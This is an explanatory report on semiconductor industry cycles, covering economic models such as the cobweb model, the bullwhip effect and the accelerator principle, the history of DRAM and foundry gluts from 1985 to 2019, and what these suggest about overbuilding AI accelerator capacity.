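# Chip industry booms and busts, and the risk that AI chip capacity outgrows demand

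## How chip booms turn into busts

Since the 1960s, the chip industry has swung between shortages, when buyers wait for chips and makers earn large profits, and gluts, when prices collapse and factories run below capacity. TechInsights' *Cyclical History of the Semiconductor Industry* (2026) lists 14 downturns since 1963, about one every 4.4 years.

In 2026 the chip industry is expanding again, this time mainly to supply AI accelerators, which are chips built for training and running AI models, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. The industry may build more capacity than buyers will pay for at prices that cover its full cost. How likely that is depends in good part on the same mechanisms that affect any industry whose factories are expensive and slow to build.

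### From a design to a working machine

Nvidia, the largest seller of accelerators, designs its chips but owns no fabs, the factories that make chips on silicon wafers. It sends its designs to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. The largest foundry is TSMC in Taiwan. Turning a blank wafer into finished circuits can take 1,400 steps. Yinug's *Chipmakers Are Ramping Up Production to Address Semiconductor Shortage* puts the time at about 12 weeks on average and 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes. Those figures date from the 2021 shortage and describe chips in general.

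The processor is of little use without memory fast enough to supply it with data. Makers of DRAM, the standard working memory of computers, stack their chips to make high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A further stage, advanced packaging, joins the HBM and the processor in one unit. TSMC calls its version for AI chips CoWoS. Yinug allowed about six weeks for packaging and testing an ordinary chip, so an order could take 26 weeks to fill. Joining stacked memory to a large processor is harder and probably takes at least six weeks.

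Server makers then build the units into machines, and the buyer installs them in a data centre. NVIDIA's *Sustainability Report Fiscal Year 2026* describes a cluster of more than 1,000 Nvidia chips for the drug company Eli Lilly that took four months to assemble. If the building or its power supply does not yet exist, the wait is longer, often by years. But with spare capacity at every step, a buyer could go from order to working machines in roughly ten months.

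Building new capacity is slow. VerWey's *No Permits, No Fabs* (2021) collected the dates of about 635 new fabs from 1990 to 2020 and found an average of 682 days between the start of construction and the start of production, not counting permits and planning. Japanese projects averaged 584 days, while American projects in the decade after 2010 averaged 918. Until new fabs open, the industry can raise output quickly only by running its existing fabs harder, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association's *Increasing Chip Production* (2022), and those fabs have little capacity to spare. Yinug reports that in an upturn fabs typically run above 80% of capacity, and some run at between 90 and 100%.

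An AI accelerator needs a processor, memory, packaging and a powered place in a data centre, so the scarcest of these limits how many can go into service. While that shortage lasts, some of the output from the other steps is surplus. A supplier that looks only at orders for its own product can easily misjudge how much the whole supply chain will use.

### Why fabs keep running at a loss

Most of a fab's costs are fixed. The building shell accounts for 20 to 40% of a new site's capital cost, according to VerWey, and machines make up most of the rest. The owner pays for both before the fab produces its first wafer.

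Suppose a chip costs $100 to make, of which $70 is its share of the cost of the plant and $30 is silicon, chemicals, power and other costs that stop when production stops. If the price falls to $60, the owner loses $40 on each chip sold but would lose $70 on each chip not made, so it is worth keeping the line running at any price above $30. Stopping and restarting also costs money, since fabs operate around the clock. When a power failure in Texas shut several chip factories for weeks in February 2021, it cost Samsung alone over $270 million.

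Chips also get cheaper to make as a fab produces more of them. The National Academies put the learning curve in semiconductors at close to 70%, so doubling output cuts the cost per chip by about 30%, compared with 10 to 15% for military aircraft. The savings come from shrinking the chip so that more fit on each wafer, and from raising the yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. A company that cuts production in a glut gives up some of those savings while its competitors continue to benefit from them.

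As a result, supply hardly shrinks when demand weakens, and prices fall instead. This effect is strongest in DRAM, which buyers treat largely as a commodity. A fab can therefore run at full capacity and still be part of an overshoot, if its chips are selling below full cost.

### Building on today's prices

Long lead times cause gluts, and fixed costs make them last. The standard account of how a glut starts is the cobweb model, which economists first developed for farm goods such as pigs. When the price is high, farmers breed more pigs. The pigs reach the market together, the price drops, and the farmers cut back, which leads to the next shortage.

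Let *p* be the gap between today's price and its normal level. Producers add *s* units of output for each dollar of that gap, and each extra unit lowers the price by *b* dollars when it arrives. The gap in the next period is then −*s* × *b* × *p*. Suppose the normal price is $100 and a temporary surge in demand lifts it to $120, with *s* = 0.8 and *b* = 1. Producers add 16 units, but the surge has passed by the time these arrive, and the price falls to $84. Producers then cut output to about 13 units below normal, and the price rises to roughly $113. The swings shrink because *s* × *b* is below 1. If producers reacted more strongly, with *s* = 1.2, the swings would grow. On a supply and demand chart, the path winds around the point where the curves cross, which gives the cobweb model its name.

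Unlike a glut of pigs, which is soon eaten, excess fab capacity lasts for many years, so the industry mostly has to wait for demand to catch up. In a growing market the wait can be short: Bain's *Technology Report* puts it at a year or two in past cycles. Announced capacity is a poor guide to how much will arrive, because producers can change their plans partway through. The OECD's *The chip landscape* warns that companies put expansion plans on hold in downturns and sometimes delay new sites indefinitely. Its examples include Intel's planned fab in Magdeburg, Germany, and Samsung's at Pyeongtaek in Korea. Because the machines cost more than the building, a company can also finish the building and leave it empty until the market improves.

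The chip industry can have a glut and a shortage at the same time, because spare capacity in one place does not always relieve a shortage in another. A foundry process tuned for radio chips is little help to a buyer of power-management chips. The OECD adds that customers are tied even more closely to a foundry when their designs rely on both its process and its advanced packaging.

More elaborate models keep the same core. In *Toward a new AI winter?*, Roman and Bertolotti (2026) use three linked equations in which investment raises supply, supply uses up demand, and investment rises with both supply and demand. When investment is too high, the system starts to oscillate. This result is suggestive at most for computing power, because the equations assume that demand falls once it is met and recovers over time, while a company that has bought computing power may well want more straight away.

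### Double ordering and the bullwhip effect

So far the producer at least knows what demand is today. In a shortage that stops being true, because orders and needs come apart.

A buyer that needs 100 chips but expects the supplier to fill only half of any order has good reason to order 200. If other buyers do the same, the supplier's orders add up to twice the real demand, and the backlog seems to justify building more capacity. Once the supplier can deliver all 200 chips, the buyer cancels 100. Orders halve even though the buyer still needs the same number of chips. They fall further if some of the extra chips have already arrived, because the buyer uses those up before ordering again. Some buyers also order the same chips from several suppliers at once, which inflates each supplier's orders in the same way. Chipmakers are aware of the problem, and Yinug mentions firms working with customers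 in 2021 to prevent double ordering.

Orders swing more than final sales even when no buyer inflates its orders to secure supply. Suppose a server maker keeps two months of sales in stock, and its sales rise from 100 a month to 110. It must replace the 110 it sold and raise its stock from 200 to 220, so it orders 130. Its supplier follows the same rule, sees orders rise from 100 to 130, and orders 190 from its own supplier. A 10% rise in final sales has become a 30% rise in orders one step up the chain and a 90% rise two steps up. The following month, with stocks full, orders drop back. This is called the bullwhip effect. Management teachers demonstrate it with a board game about beer distribution, in which players reliably produce booms and busts from nearly steady sales.

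One remedy is to make buyers sign purchase commitments, which are contracts for future supply that are expensive or impossible to cancel. Fortune (2026) reported that Nvidia's supply-related commitments rose from $50.3 billion to $95.2 billion in a single quarter. Such a commitment gives suppliers a better reason to build than a cancellable order does, but it doesn't make the demand forecast behind it more accurate. If demand falls short, the company that signed takes the loss, often as a write-down, an accounting loss on stock worth less than its recorded value.

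### The accelerator principle

Demand for machines can collapse while demand for what the machines make is still growing. Economists call the reason the accelerator principle (the name has nothing to do with AI accelerators). A producer buys equipment to replace what wears out and to meet growth, so that yearly purchases equal capacity multiplied by the sum of the replacement rate and the growth rate. With capacity of 100, replacement of 10% a year and growth that slows from 40% to 10%, the sums are these:

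| | Fast year | Slower year |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity at the start | 100 | 140 |
| Growth in demand | 40% | 10% |
| Purchases for growth | 40 | 14 |
| Purchases for replacement | 10 | 14 |
| Total purchases | 50 | 28 |

In this example, purchases fall by 44% in a year when demand grows by 10%. They would fall if demand grew by any less than about 26%.

The replacement rate strongly affects the size of the drop. If a quarter of the equipment needed replacing every year, purchases would fall by only 25%, from 65 to 49. How far AI chip makers' sales could fall therefore depends partly on how fast their chips become obsolete.

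The principle applies twice in AI, first to the chips, which are equipment for data centres, and then to the machines that make the chips. If the 100 in the table represents installed chips, slower growth in the use of computing power cuts yearly chip orders from 50 to 28. A fab built to supply 50 then has almost half its capacity unused, and the companies that sell it machines may get no orders for expansion.

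Historically, swings have grown along the supply chain from computers to chips to chipmaking equipment. *Cyclical Dynamics in Three Industries* (Tan and Mathews, 2007) found that, relative to their long-run trend, shipments of personal computers dropped by an average of 18.5 percentage points from peak to trough, while chip sales dropped by about 50 points. TechInsights puts the average downturn at 8% for chips and 20% for chipmaking equipment. Its chip figure is much smaller than the 50-point drop because sales can drop far below a steeply rising trend without falling much. The bullwhip effect and the accelerator principle both predict larger swings further up the chain, and the averages don't show which contributed more.

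### How long the cycles last, and what starts them

Tan and Mathews also dated the cycles. They adjusted worldwide chip shipments from 1976 onward for inflation and seasonal effects, then used a statistical filter to separate the long-run trend from the swings around it. Between 1977 and 2004, upturns lasted 10 quarters on average and downturns a little over nine. A second method, which fits regular waves to the data, gave a four-year cycle.

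Cycle lengths varied widely around these averages, with gaps between peaks ranging from 15 to 27 quarters. A forecaster who assumed a four-year cycle could therefore have been wrong by almost three years. More recently, Aasholm (2025), in *The deconstruction of a Semiconductor Cycle*, noted that a normal 16-quarter cycle would have peaked at the end of 2025, when sales were still growing by more than 20% a year, and questioned whether the cycle still existed. *The End of Cyclicality?*, a siliconindia cover feature from August 2000, raised the same question in the quarter that Tan and Mathews date as the peak before the deepest downturn in their series.

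The evidence partly fits the cobweb theory. Chipmakers' capital spending peaked in 1984, 1988, 1995 and 2000, the same years that sales peaked, so companies spent most just before the market turned. But growth in capacity trailed sales by only about two and a half quarters on average, much less than the time it takes to build a fab. The lag would have been longer if firms had simply waited for high prices before investing, as the cobweb theory assumes. Tan and Mathews conclude that firms were probably investing based on forecasts.

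They then estimated how much each factor contributed. Six quarters ahead, capacity accounted for roughly 30% of the unpredicted variation in chip sales, and the wider economy for about as much. Eight quarters or more ahead, the economy accounted for over 80%. These estimates deserve little weight, because the model had to estimate 26 coefficients for each variable from 40 quarters of data, all between 1994 and 2004, a decade with one enormous boom and bust. The dates of the downturns are stronger evidence, and they suggest that a chip bust doesn't require a recession. Two of the five downturns, in 1984–85 and 1995–98, came when the United States was not in recession, though the Asian financial crisis probably prolonged the later one.

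Dan Hutcheson of TechInsights found a poor correlation between excess spending in good years and the downturns that followed, although people in the industry often blame greed and expect crashes in proportion to the overspending. In Hutcheson's view, the trigger always comes from the demand side, and the long lag between spending and output turns a dip in demand into a bust. Capacity can still matter, because the amount under construction determines how exposed the industry is when an outside event sets off a downturn. The size of the AI building programme alone would therefore not reveal when a downturn will come, or even whether one will.

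### Why producers don't learn

An obvious weakness of the cobweb model is that, after several cycles, producers ought to see the next glut coming and build less. The best evidence on why they don't comes from cargo ships, which, like fabs, are expensive, slow to build and long-lived.

Greenwood and Hanson (2015), in *Waves in Ship Prices and Investment*, studied owners of dry bulk carriers, the ships that move goods such as grain and coal. When ships were earning well, their second-hand prices rose and owners ordered many new ones. Ships bought at those times earned poor returns. Buyers had paid prices that made sense only if high earnings continued, but earnings fell back towards their average, largely because the new ships arrived and competed for cargo.

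The study explains this by assuming that owners make two errors. They expect a rise in demand to last longer than it does, and they don't fully account for rivals responding to the same rise. For example, if the world is 20 ships short and ten owners notice, an owner who expects the others to hold back might order ten. If all ten do this, 100 ships arrive. An earlier version of the study, Greenwood and Hanson (2013), reports that the model matches the data only if it includes both errors. The published version adds that even modest errors can produce very large swings.

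Evidence from other industries is mixed. Hotels built during local booms go on to perform worse than others, and *Boom and Gloom* shows that a shortage of good sites does not explain this, which leaves neglect of competitors as one of the likelier causes. *An analysis of irrational behaviour in container shipping*, a master's thesis, finds that owners of container ships also expected good earnings to last longer than they did, but it finds no statistically significant link between heavy investment and poor later returns. It concludes that these owners did not neglect competition. One statistically insignificant result is weak evidence for that conclusion, but it is a reason not to assume that the bulk-shipping result applies to chips.

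Booms probably end worse in industries with many competitors. Hoberg and Phillips (2008), in *Real and Financial Industry Booms and Busts*, compared booms across many American industries. In competitive industries, high share valuations and heavy new financing preceded sharply lower cash flows and poor share returns. Where a few firms dominated, the pattern was weak and generally insignificant. Their explanation is that a firm with few rivals can see how its own expansion will affect the price. By that reasoning, the AI chip chain, with three makers of nearly all HBM and one dominant foundry, should be less prone to overbuilding than bulk shipping. The severe DRAM glut of 2023 is a reason to doubt this, because the same three memory companies dominate that market.

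### Idle factories, idle chips and overpriced shares

People who warn of an AI bubble may have any of three things in mind, and these need not happen together.

Chipmakers have excess capacity when their fabs, memory lines or packaging plants can make more than customers want to buy. The signs are low utilisation or, because high fixed costs often lead owners to keep plants running, chip prices too low to pay for the plant. Orders for new chips depend on how fast demand for computing grows (the accelerator principle), so slower growth can create excess capacity even while every chip already in a data centre is busy.

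Data centres can end up with more accelerators than their users will pay for. The signs are idle machines or rental prices too low to cover what the machines cost. Fabs may still be running at full capacity at the time, filling orders that buyers placed a year earlier. As with a fab, the owner will keep the chips in use at any price above the cost of electricity and upkeep, so others can rent computing power cheaply.

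Shares are overpriced when investors have paid more for companies than later profits justify. This can happen even when every factory and chip is in full use, if profits grow more slowly than the share price implied or competition reduces them. In the competitive growth industries that Hoberg and Phillips studied, shares in the most highly valued fifth of industries later returned over three percentage points a year less than those in the lowest fifth, after adjusting for risk. Hoberg and Phillips link the fall in share prices to the fall in cash flows, but the two are separate measurements. A crash in Nvidia's share price would be evidence about what investors had expected, but it would not show whether anyone had built too many chips.

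## Memory chips and their repeated gluts, 1985 to 2019

DRAM has had some of the chip industry's deepest gluts. Micron, an American memory maker, lost $3.8 billion over its fiscal years 2007 to 2009, according to its *FY 2009 10-K* (2009), the company's annual report to the US securities regulator. Over the same period, the quantity of DRAM it sold each year rose more than two and a half times. Makers measure this quantity in bits, the ones and zeros that a chip stores, because each generation of chips holds more of them.

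### Why memory prices swing so far

A computer maker needs a certain amount of memory and has little reason to care who made the chips. The U.S. International Trade Commission's 1998 inquiry, *DRAMs of One Megabit and Above from Taiwan*, found that buyers of memory modules typically didn't mind how many chips made up a module's total capacity. Specialised types of DRAM sold for more at first but became commodities once more companies made them.

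Because the chips are interchangeable, the last ones sold set the price for all the others. Suppose buyers want 100 units at today's price and chipmakers have produced 105. To sell the last five, a chipmaker has to offer a discount, and then the other buyers ask for it too. Dan Hutcheson, writing in Chip History, describes DRAM demand as highly price-inelastic, meaning buyers take little extra when the price drops. If the price had to fall 3% to sell each extra 1%, a 5% surplus would cut the price by about 15% and chipmakers' total revenue by about 11%. Many large computer makers buy on contract, which can delay the effect but doesn't prevent it.

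Makers still expand, because each of them gains by doing so. Much of the growth in output comes from denser designs, which fit more chips on each wafer. Lee (2015), in *The Chicken Game and the Amplified Semiconductor Cycle*, cites an industry estimate that one such step raised output by about 30%. Suppose that a wafer costs $1,000 to process and yields 1,000 chips, which sell for $1.10 each. If the new machines cost nothing, the profit or loss per wafer would be:

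| | Rivals don't upgrade (price $1.10) | Rivals upgrade (price $0.72) |
|---|---|---|
| Maker upgrades | $430 profit | $64 loss |
| Maker doesn't upgrade | $100 profit | $280 loss |

The price in the last column is lower because the rivals' extra chips have reached the market. Upgrading is the better choice in both columns, but when everyone upgrades, a profit of $100 becomes a loss of $64. A maker that doesn't upgrade falls behind permanently. In Lee's example, the price of a 4-megabit chip dropped from around $40 to about $2 within four years, and makers whose costs didn't fall as quickly could not survive.

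The press called the DRAM race of 2007 a chicken game, after the contest in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. The name fits the end of a bust, when the weakest makers have to give way, but it fits the decision to upgrade less well, because in the table a maker does better to upgrade even if its rivals do the same.

In a glut, memory prices fall faster than makers' costs. Falling prices alone don't show a glut. Micron (1999) put the long-run fall in memory prices at about 30% a year, which makers can withstand as long as their costs fall as fast.

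### The glut of 1985 and Intel's exit

The bust of the mid-1980s followed a boom in personal computers. When the computer industry slumped in 1985, memory makers were producing far more chips than it could use. Tedium (2016) cites magazine advertisements in which a 256-kilobit chip fell from $8.95 in January to $2.95 in September. The older 64-kilobit chip fell from $3.50 to as little as 35 cents within 18 months. Advertised prices are a rough guide to what large computer makers paid, but a 67% drop in eight months is far more than normal technical progress would explain.

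Intel, which had introduced the first commercially successful DRAM chip in 1970, decided early in 1985 to leave the business. According to Lee, it left because it could not match the costs of Japanese makers, which had added capacity in the downturns of the 1970s while American firms cut back. A glut hurts high-cost makers first, but Intel's costs might have driven it out later even without one. Most other American makers had stopped producing DRAM by 1986. In December 1985, the US Commerce Department upheld a complaint that Japanese companies were dumping memory chips (selling them at unfairly low prices), but the ruling came too late for these American makers.

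Memory prices kept falling until late 1987. A shortage followed in 1988, when the price per bit rose by 45%. The market turned about three years after the slump began.

### A glut while consumption doubled

In 1995, demand for DRAM exceeded supply, and Micron's gross margin, the share of sales left after manufacturing costs, was 55%. Micron began building a very large fab in Lehi, Utah, while companies in Taiwan also built new fabs. By February 1996, prices had fallen so far that Micron stopped construction at Lehi. By September 1999, it had spent $707 million on the structure and still had no date for finishing it. The site eventually went to a joint venture with Intel, which began operating in 2006 and made flash memory, the kind that keeps its contents without power.

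American consumption of DRAM grew throughout this bust, which shows that a glut can occur even when buyers are using more chips. According to the U.S. International Trade Commission, consumption measured in bits grew by 83% in 1996 and 106% in 1997, and was 109% higher in the first nine months of 1998 than in the same period of 1997. Supply grew even faster. The commission explained that supply and demand are chronically out of balance because a new fab or a denser design adds a large block of output at once, while demand grows more steadily. Some of the growth in consumption was probably a response to lower prices, and demand at the old prices may have been much weaker.

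Tech Monitor reported that Micron's average price per megabit fell by 75% in fiscal 1997. Micron reported further falls of about 60% in 1998 and 37% in 1999, so by 1999 a megabit cost about a quarter of its 1997 price. If prices had fallen at the usual 30% a year, it would have cost about half. Micron earned $844 million in fiscal 1995 and lost $247 million in 1998.

In January 1998 the research firm Dataquest (1998) expected supply and demand to move back towards balance around the end of the year, provided chipmakers held down their capital spending. Micron's chip business returned to a small operating profit in fiscal 1999, about three years after work at Lehi stopped, but the company as a whole still made a loss.

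By October 1998, Texas Instruments had sold its memory operations to Micron. That month Intel invested $500 million in Micron, partly to support the supply of next-generation memory (Intel, 1998). Intel depended on memory and was willing to fund a supplier's continued investment even during a glut.

### The race of 2006 and the crash that followed

The next big boom began with a shortage in 2006. Lee traces the shortage partly to higher-than-expected computer sales in China and other emerging markets. Samsung, the largest DRAM maker, had also switched some of its lines to flash memory around the time Apple needed large quantities for the iPod Nano. Every DRAM maker earned unusually high profits, and Powerchip in Taiwan had an operating margin of 43% in the last quarter of the year. Makers expected Microsoft's new operating system, Windows Vista, to at least double the memory in each computer.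 Credit was also easy to get, and Taiwan's financial sector put about $25 billion into the island's DRAM makers.

Much of the new capacity came from replacing 8-inch wafers with 12-inch ones, which yield more chips in each production step. *Memory*, by the McKinsey consultants Bauer, Burghardt and colleagues (2016), cites figures showing that global DRAM and flash capacity rose from about 850,000 wafers a month in 2005 to about 2.1 million in 2008. Windows Vista disappointed, and the market went from shortage to glut in about a year. By April 2007, contract prices for DRAM were close to its cash cost of production.

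Most makers kept to their investment plans anyway. Samsung had cut DRAM output when prices fell in 2005, but it made 31% more in the second quarter of 2007 than a year earlier. The German maker Qimonda decided to build a new fab in Singapore. Powerchip, Elpida of Japan and Hynix of Korea didn't announce cutbacks until September 2008.

Overcapacity seems to have started the DRAM bust of 2007 and 2008, and the financial crisis then made it much worse by reducing computer sales and credit at the same time. Contract prices were already near cash cost four months before banks stopped lending to one another in August 2007. Micron's average DRAM price fell by 51% in the fiscal year that ended less than three weeks before Lehman Brothers went bankrupt on 15 September 2008. Hutcheson blames the financial crisis for the crash in Chip History's *The DRAM crash of 2008*, pointing out that open-market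 prices fell by 21% in the week after the bankruptcy and then at a rate of about 40% a quarter for the rest of the year.

DRAM makers lost about $8 billion in the first three quarters of 2008, according to Lee, and by the end of the year some chips were selling for less than the materials in them. At prices like that, companies lose cash on every chip they make, so they no longer have the usual reason to keep a fab running. In March 2009 the Taiwanese companies Powerchip and Promos were using only 23% and 15% of their capacity, while Samsung was using 89% and Micron 100%. Lee's figures for ten producers average about 67% when weighted by capacity. The deepest cuts came from Taiwanese companies that had borrowed heavily to expand and were running out of money.

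A purchase commitment protects a supplier only as long as the buyer can pay. Qimonda, which filed for bankruptcy in January 2009, defaulted on a contract to buy chips from Inotera, a Taiwanese manufacturer. Micron had recently bought Qimonda's stake in Inotera and taken on purchase obligations of its own, and it recorded $95 million in charges for Inotera's unused capacity.

The market recovered quickly, but only briefly. Worldwide DRAM sales fell from $34.0 billion in 2006 to $22.7 billion in 2009, then jumped to $39.7 billion in 2010, according to Bauer and colleagues. Micron (2009) reported that its gross margin on memory rose from −30% to +11% in a single quarter of 2009, though part of the gain came from selling stock it had already written down. Micron's average DRAM price then fell by 23% in one quarter in late 2010, according to a quarterly report carried by TechPowerUp. By 2012,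 worldwide sales were down to $26.4 billion. Lee blames the decline on the continued move to denser designs, along with weak computer sales.

Elpida, which had once announced that it would overtake Samsung, was the main casualty. Japan's government had rescued it in 2009 with 30 billion yen, and banks had lent it more. The rescue probably prolonged the glut by keeping Elpida's fabs in production. Elpida filed for bankruptcy in February 2012 with debts of $5.6 billion, but its fabs weren't removed from the industry, because Micron completed its purchase of the company the following year and took them over.

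### Three makers and the claim that the cycle had ended

In 1995 the ten largest DRAM makers had about 80% of the market. By 2013 Samsung, SK Hynix (formerly Hynix) and Micron had more than 90%. Hitachi, NEC, Mitsubishi, IBM and LG had also left. Bauer and colleagues found that memory makers created no economic value between 1996 and 2012, meaning their returns didn't cover their cost of capital.

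Rising costs kept new companies out. Lee puts the cost of an efficient chip factory at $4 million in 1971 and $3 billion in 2004. Samsung used its cash to invest during downturns, when its rivals were cutting back. From 1993 to 2000, it spent 4.7 times as much a year on DRAM as the average for the four largest Japanese makers.

Some observers concluded that three makers could avoid gluts. *After 43 Years, DRAM Market Finally Reaches Maturity* (Design & Reuse, 2013) pointed out that only these three could still afford to invest in new fabs. Lee predicted that the cycle would eventually disappear as the industry became more concentrated. Bauer and colleagues thought that makers had behaved "more rationally" since 2012 by putting profit ahead of market share, but warned that new fabs could still cause periods of oversupply.

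The evidence at the time was fairly good. Prices had been stable since 2013, and the three makers had held back from expanding. Their restraint and the earlier closures had reduced DRAM wafer output by 15% between 2008 and 2015, while smartphones and data centres had added to demand. This restraint probably helped cause the next shortage. In 2017 the price per bit rose 47%, the largest jump since 1988.

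The makers responded by spending heavily. *Is this time different for the DRAM market?* (De Maesschalck, September 2018) describes a split among analysts. Some expected that having only three suppliers would keep the market stable, while others expected prices to swing as violently as before. Micron's revenue had just peaked, at $8.4 billion for the quarter that ended in August. The industry association SEMI (2018) noted that its index of the memory inventory cycle had been falling since the end of 2017, as it had before earlier slowdowns, even as the official forecast for growth in memory sales in 2018 rose to 30.5%.

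Average DRAM prices fell by nearly 50% in 2019, according to Semiconductor Digest. That fall was about as large as those Micron reported for 2008 and 2009, so consolidation had not ended the price swings. Micron (2019) reported revenue of $4.8 billion for the quarter to May 2019, 39% less than a year earlier.

Consolidation had made gluts easier to survive. Micron still earned $561 million in the quarter to August 2019 (Micron, 2019), and none of the three makers failed. The main difference was that they earned more before the bust. In 2007, Micron's memory business spent $83 on manufacturing for every $100 of sales, so it lost money when prices halved, even though its costs fell sharply. In the quarter to May 2018, the company spent only $39 per $100 of sales, so it could have covered its manufacturing costs at half the price even if those costs hadn't fallen.

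Forecasters disagreed about how long the glut would last. In January 2020 the research firm Objective Analysis argued in eeNews Europe that capital spending in 2018 had been so extreme that a shortage was unlikely to return soon, and predicted that DRAM revenue would fall by another 25%. Semiconductor Digest reported that market participants had begun the year expecting prices and revenue to rise. The pandemic then caused a surge in orders for computers and servers in the first half of 2020, so it isn't clear how long recovery would have taken without that surge.

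The glut of 2023 is further evidence that the cycle had not ended. Micron's revenue that year was about 50% lower than in 2022, according to the University of Iowa (2024).

### More bits for less money

Revenue can fall because buyers are getting fewer chips or because they are getting more chips at lower prices. Micron's accounts show which happened. The figures below compare each fiscal year with the one before. The 1998 and 1999 figures cover all of Micron's memory chips, and the rest cover only DRAM. The 2012 figures come from a results announcement carried by TechPowerUp.

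| Fiscal year | Volume sold | Average price | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | +110% | −60% | −20% |
| 1999 | +187% | −37% | +81% |
| 2008 | about +70% | −51% | −15% |
| 2009 | +56% | −52% | −23% |
| 2012 | +59% | −45% | −12% |

Volume grew by more than half in each of these years, including the four in which revenue fell. But Micron is only one company, and it survived, so some of its growth may have come from taking sales from failing rivals. Its 1999 volume also included output from the operations it bought from Texas Instruments.

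Figures for the whole market are similar. According to Hutcheson, the price per bit fell by 50% or more in both 2007 and 2008. Worldwide DRAM revenue fell by 7% in 2007 and 25% in 2008. If his price figures are yearly averages, the number of bits sold must have risen by at least 86% in 2007 and 50% in 2008. The American consumption figures for 1996 to 1998 show the same pattern.

The evidence for 2019 is less direct. In the quarter to May, Micron's revenue was 39% lower than a year earlier, but its cost of goods sold was only 4% lower. That suggests prices fell sharply while the quantity sold held up fairly well, although a change in the cost per chip could hide some change in volume.

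The number of bits sold can overstate the number in use. Hutcheson notes that in a crash, makers sell whatever they can for cash, and some of the chips end up in other companies' inventories. Computer makers put others into their machines at deep discounts, so buyers get more memory for the same price. Stockpiling can hardly explain growth of more than 50% a year over several years, but it could make growth in a single year look larger than the growth in use.

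Output kept rising even when makers closed lines, because each wafer they still processed held more bits. In fiscal 2009 Micron stopped making DRAM at its fab in Boise and slowed production at other sites, yet it produced 52% more DRAM bits than the year before. Denser designs were offsetting the industry's cuts in capital spending, according to an article published during that slump by the design-software company Cadence.

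The gluts helped buyers who still had money to spend. A dollar bought about twice as much DRAM from Micron in fiscal 2009 as it had a year earlier. But the capacity that makers decided not to build during a glut was missing when demand recovered. Micron and Intel, for example, had finished the building for a flash-memory fab in Singapore in late 2008 but agreed not to install machines until the market improved. The shortages of 1988 and 2017 both followed periods in which makers had left the industry or held back from expanding.

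A future memory glut may bring buyers fewer extra bits. By 2019, makers could cut their costs by at most about 10% a year, according to Semiconductor Digest, whereas Micron had cut the cost of a bit of DRAM by 40% in fiscal 2009. Most of the 2009 saving came from denser designs, which also supplied the extra output. If density now improves more slowly, makers will have to install more machines to increase supply, and a freeze in investment will affect buyers sooner. Slower gains may also help to explain why TechInsights' *$1.6 Trillion in Profit* (2026) attributes the latest rise in DRAM revenue forecasts entirely to higher prices rather than greater volume.

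## Foundries, the slump of 2001 and TSMC's caution afterwards

Unlike a memory maker, a foundry makes chips only to order, so when demand drops its machines stand idle. The main sign of a foundry glut is low utilisation, and prices move much less.

Company accounts show how the two kinds of bust differ. In fiscal 2009, Micron sold 56% more DRAM at prices 52% lower. In 2001, TSMC sold 37% fewer wafers than the year before, but its revenue fell by only 24%, according to its annual report, *Form 20-F* (2004). Its revenue per wafer rose by about 20%, or 11% in US dollars, probably because a larger share of its remaining orders used newer, more expensive processes. At its Taiwanese rival UMC, output fell by 41% and revenue by 40%, according to UMC's *Form 20-F*. UMC's average price fell by about 7% the following year. A foundry gains little by cutting prices further, because a chip designer with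 unsold stock has no use for more chips.

Foundries also get little warning of a slump. UMC's customers usually ordered about two months before shipment, while a new fab takes around two years to build. Some of a foundry's work is overflow from companies with their own fabs, such as Motorola and Philips. In a slump, these companies bring production back in-house to keep their own machines busy, so foundry orders can fall further than chip sales. Such companies' share of TSMC's sales fell from 36% in the first quarter of 2001 to 28% in the last, according to TSMC's *2001 4th Quarter Results* (2002).

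### The slump of 2001

TSMC was still expanding when the slump began. TSMC's *4Q'2000 Investor Conference* reported that capacity had grown by 80% in 2000 and would grow by another 33% in 2001. Some of the growth in 2000 came from buying two Taiwanese chipmakers, which gave TSMC more capacity without adding to the world's total. UMC's capacity grew by 26% in 2001.

Then orders collapsed, and TSMC's sales fell by 26.6% in the first quarter of 2001 (TSMC, 2001). Its utilisation dropped from 105% in the last quarter of 2000 to 70%, 44% and 41% over the next three quarters. (Utilisation can exceed 100% because a fab's rated capacity allows for expected downtime.) In the third quarter of 2001, utilisation reached a low of 36% at UMC and was 22% at Chartered, a foundry in Singapore, according to Burggraaf's (2002) review of Asian foundries.

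Forecasters underestimated the slump even after it had begun. In May 2001 the industry's statistics body, WSTS, expected world chip sales to fall by 13.5% from the $204.4 billion of 2000, according to Computerworld (2001). The Register (2001) reported that by October WSTS expected only $139 billion, a fall of 32%. Actual sales matched the October forecast, according to Vision Systems Design's *SIA reports $139 billion in sales for 2001 global chip market* (2002).

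The table gives the two foundries' yearly figures. Both companies report wafers of all sizes as 8-inch equivalents. A US dollar was worth about 34 New Taiwan dollars (NT$) in 2001.

| | 2000 | 2001 | 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC: wafers sold | 3.41 million | 2.16 million | 2.68 million |
| TSMC: utilisation | 106% | 51% | 73% |
| TSMC: capital expenditure | NT$104 billion | NT$70 billion | NT$55 billion |
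| UMC: wafers produced | 2.59 million | 1.52 million | 1.94 million |
| UMC: utilisation | 100% | 47% | 65% |
| UMC: capital expenditure | NT$83 billion | NT$43 billion | NT$36 billion |

New capacity made the slump worse, but lost orders caused most of the fall in utilisation. If UMC had added no capacity in 2001, its utilisation would still have fallen to about 59%, so the expansion accounts for about 12 of the 53 percentage points of decline. By the time orders fell, it was too late to stop most of the expansion. TSMC had planned to increase capacity by 33% in 2001 and still increased it by 28%.

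The companies had more control over fabs they had not yet started or equipped. In April 2001 TSMC postponed construction of two fabs for 12-inch wafers in southern Taiwan, according to Semiconductor Digest (2001). It decided to finish the building for a third but delay installing the machines. UMC had agreed in March 2001 to build a 12-inch fab in Singapore with the German chipmaker Infineon and a Singaporean state investor, at an expected cost of $3.6 billion. The partners didn't start installing machines until January 2003. UMC also said it would cut its 8-inch capacity by about a third, but its total capacity in 2002 was only 9% lower than in 2001.

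Companies that make chipmaking machines bore much of the adjustment. Their worldwide sales fell by 41% in 2001, from $47.7 billion to $28.1 billion, according to Semiconductor Digest (2002). Their sales in Taiwan fell by 65%, according to Electronics Online's *Chip equipment sales fall*. Both declines were steeper than the 32% drop in chip sales, as the accelerator principle predicts.

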